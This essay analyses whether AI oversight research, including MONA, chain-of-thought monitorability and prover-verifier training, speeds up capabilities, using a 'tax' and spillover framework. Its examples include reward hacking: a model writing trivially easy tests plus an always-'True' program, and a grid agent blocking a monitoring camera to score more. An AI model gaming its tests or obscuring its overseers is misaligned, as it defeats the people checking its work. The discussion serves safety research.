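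In one problem, the program receives the lengths of a triangle's three sides and must return "True" if at least two are equal and "False" otherwise. Suppose the model writes ten correct tests, all with sides such as 3, 3 and 5, for which the answer is "True". A program that always returns "True" would pass them all. The table compares that program with an honest attempt that contains a bug. The figures are invented and leave out small adjustments for format and length. They are based on half of the researchers' separate tests having the answer "False".

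| What the model writes | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Total reward | Separate tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tests with the answer "True", and a program that always returns "True" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 50% |
| Ten varied tests, and a program with a bug | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 80% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with the total reward, so it favours the easy tests. Once the tests are easy, training does little to teach the model to solve the problem. With MONA, the test-writing step earns 0.1 in both cases, so training does not push the model towards easier tests. The model then has to write a program that works on varied inputs.

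The actual results, which Farquhar and colleagues plot without listing values, followed this pattern in ten training runs for each method. Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned more training reward but did poorly on the separate, high-quality tests. Models trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote much better programs, even though both methods used the same ratings. *T* is therefore positive if we measure the reward and negative if we measure what the developer wanted.

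The researchers built the flaw into the task and prompted the model to be a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. The experiment therefore shows that the two measures can point in opposite directions, but not how often they do in practice. The result also depends on the baseline. If a developer noticed the easy tests and had the grader check coverage too, ordinary reinforcement learning might match or outperform MONA.

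### Lost reward and lost ability

Measured reward can drop because the agent stops exploiting a flaw in the reward or because it gets worse at the task. A simpler experiment shows the difference. An agent moves around a grid and has to push one of two blocks into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a block go in. The agent earns one point for each block in the hole and loses a small amount for each move.

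An agent that pushes one block in earns slightly less than 1. If it first uses a block to obstruct the camera's view, it can push both in and earn nearly 2. An agent trained with MONA did not learn this trick, so it earned about one point less. It lost no ability the designers wanted, because the task was to deliver a single block.

MONA can also make a system less skilled. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, that baffled experts and later proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to find such a move, because an overseer would not have seen the point of it. Go has a perfectly specified reward, so missing that move would reduce skill without preventing any exploitation of the reward.

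The amount of ability lost depends on the quality of the overseer's predictions. The researchers prove that MONA produces an optimal agent if those predictions are perfect and training finds the best action at each step. If the predictions instead assume that an expert will complete the task, the agent does at least as well as one that imitates the expert perfectly. In the grid experiment, adding errors to the predictions made the agents that planned the fewest steps ahead less reliable. Letting agents plan a few steps further helped, but those that planned too far ahead used the camera trick again.

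Part of a measured tax may therefore be no loss to a developer, who wants programs that work rather than programs that only pass easy tests. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's September guidelines also recommend that developers avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their training tasks. A developer could use a method like MONA to get a better product, even though the model would receive a lower reward. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend this yet. They think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems and instead advise more monitoring and detection of such exploits.

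### What a capabilities developer could reuse

Both lines of research have by-products. OpenAI has released datasets and code from its monitorability evaluations so that other developers can report results for their own models. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) provides a prompt that a language model can use to score whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output, which the paper calls coverage.

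A developer could use the coverage score to choose solutions for distillation, because student models learn poorly when steps are missing. Scores for how easily people can follow the reasoning would probably help less, since student models learned well from R1's reasoning even though people found it hard to follow. Emmons and colleagues offer their prompt for a different purpose, to help developers track how design decisions affect monitorability.

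OpenAI's findings on reasoning length could interest a developer who has limited computer memory or training computation and doesn't mind long answers. But saving those resources this way takes more computation per answer, and researchers already knew that longer reasoning can raise accuracy.

MONA's approval signal looks more useful. Agents often learn slowly on long tasks because they get feedback only at the end, and a good prediction of each step's value would provide it sooner. But developers had similar ideas before MONA. Farquhar and colleagues cite 2021 work by Cheng and colleagues that also combined short-sighted training with guidance about the future to improve learning. MONA also rules out the easiest way to get such predictions, automatic labels like Math-Shepherd's, because they depend on how a model's attempts turn out. A developer interested only in performance would have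 no reason to accept that restriction.

The researchers also published little that others could use directly to train language models. They released code for the grid experiment but withheld proprietary details of how they trained Gemini.

Monitoring itself may be the most plausible source of capability gains. If a monitor shows that a model is passing coding tests by cheating, engineers can fix the tests, and the model then has to learn to program. Outsiders would struggle to trace this benefit because it doesn't require anyone to reuse a dataset or an algorithm.

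These examples show only what developers could do. A lack of use outside safety research would only weakly support the inference, because MONA appeared in January 2025, OpenAI's evaluations appeared that December, and companies keep many training details private. Chen and colleagues built their critic within about a year of the prover-verifier game, but DeepSeek's proof system came three years after DeepMind's study of process supervision, and its connection to that study is uncertain.

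It still seems reasonable to forecast low spillover from both methods, mainly because they leave few by-products and developers already had similar techniques. The forecast would not change if the monitorability tax were zero, or if MONA had earned as much reward as ordinary training.

The spillover *S* could be negative. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and that its new safety requirements as a whole slow its releases. If a poor monitorability result led a developer to delay a model or reject an efficient architecture, the research would make the most advanced systems less capable than they would otherwise be, at least for a time.

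## Estimating spillover without relying on the tax

A developer can discard a prover that scores poorly and keep the verifier trained alongside it, so the tax *T* and the spillover *S* can differ in size and even in sign.

### A tax and a gain from the same experiment

In an invented example, an ordinary solver scores 80 on a mathematics test and a prover trained for checkable solutions scores 60, so *T* is 20. A developer who doesn't care about legibility samples two answers to each question from the ordinary solver and keeps the one the prover's verifier scores higher.

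The benefit depends on how the solver's mistakes are spread. Suppose it always gets 70% of the questions right, gets another 20% right half the time, and never solves the last 10%. Its average is 70 + 10 = 80. The verifier's choice matters only when one of the two answers is right and the other wrong, which happens on half of the middle group. If the verifier picks the right answer in a share *v* of those cases, the new score is:

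70 + 20 × (0.25 + 0.5*v*) = 75 + 10*v*

A verifier that guesses (*v* = 0.5) leaves the score at 80, and one that is right 90% of the time raises it to 84. So *T* = 20 and *S* = +4, and calculating *S* doesn't require the prover's score of 60.

The figure of +4 is correct only if this solver is the most capable system available and nobody else would have built an equally good verifier. If a public verifier already brought the solver to 83, *S* would be 1. If another laboratory would have published an equivalent six months later, *S* would be 4 points for half a year and zero after that. The second sample also doubles the computation, and if the developer could have reached 82 by using the extra computation for longer reasoning, the research added only 2 points. *S* could exceed 4 if somebody later managed to use the verifier as a training reward.

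Conversely, a method that raises the solver's score from 80 to 85 has a *T* of −5, but its *S* is about zero if developers already know an easier way to reach 87.

### How far a tax should move a forecast

A tax could still be useful as a clue. Suppose half of all oversight methods have low spillover and half have high spillover, and that researchers find a tax in 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. These numbers are invented too. Out of 100 methods, 30 have a tax and low spillover, and 20 have a tax and high spillover. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a method with a tax has low spillover:

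(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6

Learning about the tax moves the forecast from 50% to 60%. Someone who started at 90%, perhaps because safety researchers are a small part of the field, would move only to 93%.

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates, here 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Raising the probability of low spillover from 50% to 90% would take a ratio of 9, for example if 90% of low-spillover methods had a tax and only 10% of high-spillover ones did. The best-known cases don't suggest a ratio anywhere near that high. Human feedback training lowered benchmark scores and then spread through the industry, while process supervision had a reported negative tax and seems to have mattered less to leading reasoning models than that result suggested. But people wrote about these two cases because they were interesting. A fair estimate of the rates would need a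 full list of the methods published in some period, the tax first measured for each, and later judgements of spillover by people who hadn't seen the tax. Nobody seems to have done this.

A tax would be better evidence if researchers had measured it on a large model, at equal computation, on work that customers pay for, but a different kind of evidence would help more. Suppose researchers also test the by-products and find no use for them, and that this happens with 80% of low-spillover methods and 30% of high-spillover ones. The ratio of those rates is about 2.67. Multiplying it by the tax's ratio of 1.5 gives 4, which raises the probability of low spillover from 50% to 80%. The multiplication is valid only if the two findings are independent among methods with the same level of spillover. Ten measurements of the same tax aren't independent in this way, because after the first few they only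 confirm that the loss is real.

### Measuring capabilities externalities

Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed their test for capabilities externalities because a more intelligent model can avoid more accidents but can also do more damage. If a method improves both a safety metric and general capability, they consider its overall effect on safety unclear. They therefore recommend improving the balance of safety to capabilities, and advise more cautious researchers to avoid externalities altogether.

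Their method is good at finding capability gains within goals that sound like safety goals. They split truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (having the right level of confidence) and honesty, and point out that work on accuracy clearly advances general capabilities. They also warned in 2022 that training on people's preferences about tasks such as summarisation and coding would make models more capable, since "users prefer smarter models". Their warning, which they reached by asking what the training rewarded, was a better guide to how human feedback training would develop than InstructGPT's losses in reading comprehension.

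The prover in the example would easily pass their test because its accuracy fell, but their wording also allows a stricter one. They ask researchers to measure whether a method "can be used to increase general capabilities", and a developer can do that with this method by keeping the verifier. They don't specify which product of the research to measure.

Elsewhere in the paper, they object to requiring a direct link between a piece of safety research and a particular failure. They argue that accidents in complex systems have diffuse causes, including competitive pressure and the cost of safety features. Capability gains also have diffuse causes, such as a shared dataset or a product that attracts investment, and a test of one model's accuracy can't detect them.

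### What benchmark correlations measure

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability. They put scores from 12 capability benchmarks on a common scale and calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that varied most across models. This capability score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among 26 chat models. They ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings. This correlation is 100% if the rankings match, around zero if they are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

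The table shows some of their results, with scores arranged so that higher means safer. Oversight researchers have used the first two benchmarks in experiments.

| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability (%) | Correlation with training computation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 77.7 | 77.2 |
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8 | 91.6 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7 | 79.8 |
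| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9 | −31.6 |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8 | −66.8 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. Ren and colleagues conclude that many scalable oversight methods "tend to be repackaged approaches to general capability enhancement".

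The correlations can't support that conclusion by themselves, because they describe models, not the influence of research. The 88.8% correlation shows that models that do well on other tasks usually also do well at answering questions about long passages. It would probably be much the same if no oversight researcher had ever used QuALITY. A typical oversight experiment holds the model fixed and tests whether some procedure helps a weaker judge reach the right answer. The correlation across models would be the same whether the procedure helped the judge or misled it.

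The Brier score, a common measure of how good a model's probabilities are, combines calibration error with a term that shrinks as accuracy rises. Ren and colleagues found that across chat models it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, but they accept that it may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model. The same could be true of GPQA.

They reply that norms such as holding the model fixed have historically been weak, and that once a benchmark becomes popular, researchers feel pressure to raise the score by making the model more capable. This is a reasonable worry about incentives, but it doesn't measure what any particular paper contributed. The correlations are more useful for interpreting *T*. If a method lowers a model's GPQA score, the model has probably lost some general ability that developers care about.

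### Tracing influence and testing by-products

Citations and adoption are closer to what *S* measures, but they can understate or overstate it. Citations miss ideas that spread by conversation or inside companies, and they include papers that researchers cite only out of courtesy. Even a clear acknowledgement, such as the one *SPC* gives the prover-verifier game, shows only how an idea arrived, and the idea might have arrived another way without that source.

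The timing of similar work gives some indication of spillover. If several groups independently publish similar methods within a few months, none of them brought the method forward by much. A long gap between the first publication and the next suggests a larger effect, though it could also mean that nobody else wanted the method yet. Habryka relied on such a gap in his argument about human feedback training.

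He also recalled, in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, that in two years of arguments the main disagreement had been whether the method removed obstacles to commercial use, not whether others would have developed it anyway. Estimating *S* requires answering both questions, and the answers are connected. Christiano argues in the essay that the more valuable a method is, the more certain others are to develop it. If he is right, a single research group does least to bring forward the methods that add most to capabilities, which limits *S* for the most useful methods.

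Testing the by-products directly avoids some of this guesswork. For a method that trains a prover and a verifier, researchers could run three experiments:

- Selection: let the verifier choose among the best available solver's answers, and compare it with a majority vote and an existing verifier at equal computation.
- Reward: train a solver on the verifier's scores alone, then use a hidden answer key to see how accurate it becomes before it starts exploiting the verifier.
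- Teaching: compare student models trained on the prover's solutions with students trained on ordinary ones.

The selection test would often take little extra work, since the researchers already have a verifier and probably a baseline solver. It could have settled a question that the OpenAI experiment left open. But these tests cover only the by-products that researchers think of, and researchers usually run them on small models. A verifier that doesn't improve capabilities today may also start to do so after other people develop it further.

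These tests could also increase the spillover they are meant to measure. If a team publishes a four-point gain from its verifier, other developers learn which part of its work to keep. The team could avoid this by running the tests before deciding whether to release the verifier.

### How long a tax lasts

A developer who considers a method two years after publication faces the tax at that time. Hendrycks and Mazeika encourage safety researchers to make safety features reduce capabilities less, so that future developers will include more of these features. Part of the field is therefore trying to make taxes temporary. Kim and Lee needed 19 months to bring the measured legibility tax close to zero, and AI agents may soon do this kind of work much faster.

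In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to fix ten problems, including deception, giving in to users' mistaken beliefs, and following instructions hidden in a document. For each problem, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and the search ran for up to 48 hours. The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the starting model's safety score and a perfect one. Each agent cost roughly $4 an hour, so a 48-hour search with five agents would cost about $960, plus model training.

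To be eligible, a method also had to pass a general capability check made up of 300 academic questions from MMLU, 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 200 instruction-following prompts from IFEval. A method failed only if its 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. With so few questions, a method could lower a score by roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass.

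The best methods kept or raised the MMLU score in eight of the ten cases and the GSM8K score in seven. The largest reported losses in mathematics were 10 points for the method against reward hacking and 5 for the one against social bias. Scores on IFEval fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a summary for general readers, claims that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". The researchers are more careful in their own blog post, where they say the fixes largely preserved capabilities. They are more careful still in an appendix to the paper, where they acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but can't show that capability is unchanged.

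Any one of the ten drops on IFEval could be due to chance. But if the methods had no effect on instruction-following and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all ten falling would be 1 in 1,024. That figure overstates the evidence because it assumes the runs were independent, when they used the same 200 prompts and several shared a starting model. A real tax still seems the most likely explanation. The search may have encouraged it, since it ranked methods by safety score alone and an agent gained nothing by keeping its losses far below the limit. The agents did look for ways to stay within the limit, and one recorded that mixing in more ordinary prompts was an easy way to "buy back capability margin".

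The experiment therefore shows that agents can cheaply find methods whose tax stays below a fairly loose limit, not that they can remove the tax. Checking a stricter limit would require much larger tests. The width of a confidence interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a loss of 3 points instead of 12 would take about 16 times as many questions.

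It is also uncertain how well this would work for scalable oversight, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner give as an example of a harder task to supervise. They chose problems that public benchmarks can measure. The legibility tax can partly be measured in a similar way, because an answer key measures accuracy and a small verifier can stand in for human readers. An agent could look for training methods that raise accuracy while keeping the verifier's performance steady, but people would still have to check whether the solutions had stayed readable.

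If such searches become routine, developers will often be able to adopt a method that had a large tax at publication. Such a tax would then be about as common among methods that spread as among those that don't, and the ratio in Bayes' rule would move towards 1. A tax that remained after a serious attempt to remove it would be better evidence that developers won't adopt the method, though they could still use its verifier.

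### How low spillover has to be

A method whose *S* is small but positive may still advance safety more than capabilities. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, argues in *A note about differential technological development* that this isn't enough to make the work worthwhile, because some research can't be hurried by adding people.

He illustrates this with a toy model in which aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI) takes 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that many people can work on at once. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many researchers are available. If AGI is 26 years away, there is one year to spare. If research completes all 900 person-years of divisible work but brings AGI forward by two years, only 24 years remain, which is too short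 to solve the four long problems. The acceptable spillover is therefore less than one year, no matter how much safety work the research completes.

The result depends heavily on the 26 years. If AGI were 40 years away, losing two would do no harm, and if it were 20 years away, the long problems would remain unsolved in any case. One commenter asked Soares for quantities, and supplying some is probably the most convincing reply to him. Suppose that the time to spare is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and +10 years. Bringing AGI forward by *d* years then makes the decisive difference with probability *d*/20. For two years that is 10%, and for one week it is about 0.1%. Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks for the whole effect of ChatGPT would give 0.8 to 1.5%. These increases in risk are serious if the stakes are as high as Soares thinks, but research that lowered the risk by more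 would still be worth doing.

The calculation also shows why the average value of *S* isn't enough. A 1% chance of bringing AGI forward by two years has the same average as bringing it forward by about a week for certain. If there is exactly one year to spare, losing a week does no harm, but a 1% chance of losing two years is a 1% chance of failure.

Soares could answer that the benefit is smaller than it looks, because completing the divisible work achieves nothing if the long problems remain unsolved. Whether this applies to scalable oversight depends on whether it is divisible work or one of the long problems. Another commenter noted that many oversight methods improve capabilities when they work well, and that they are central to some plans for alignment while taking time away from others. One plan that relies on them is to develop a craft good enough to align current systems, then use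 those systems to help align the next ones before anyone builds them. On that plan, oversight research is one of the steps that must be finished in sequence and in time. Someone who expects alignment to require a new theory of minds would see the same research as mostly using up the time available.

A gain in capability doesn't always bring AGI closer, either. A third commenter asked whether building AGI involves its own problems that take a long time to solve, however many people work on them. If so, a gain of four points on a mathematics test may save no time at all, because those problems would still take just as long. The commenter suspected that Soares thinks few such problems remain.

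Automated researchers could either weaken or strengthen the case for tolerating spillover. *Can we safely automate alignment research* predicts that they will be able to do a huge amount of empirical work, including on scalable oversight. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents proposed 1,601 methods across all their runs. If divisible work becomes this easy, there is less reason to give up calendar time for it now, which strengthens Soares's case. But if AI systems could also do the slow conceptual work faster than people, the 25 years would shrink, and more spillover would be tolerable. The experiment offers no evidence about conceptual work, since its agents worked only on problems where they could check their success against a benchmark within hours.
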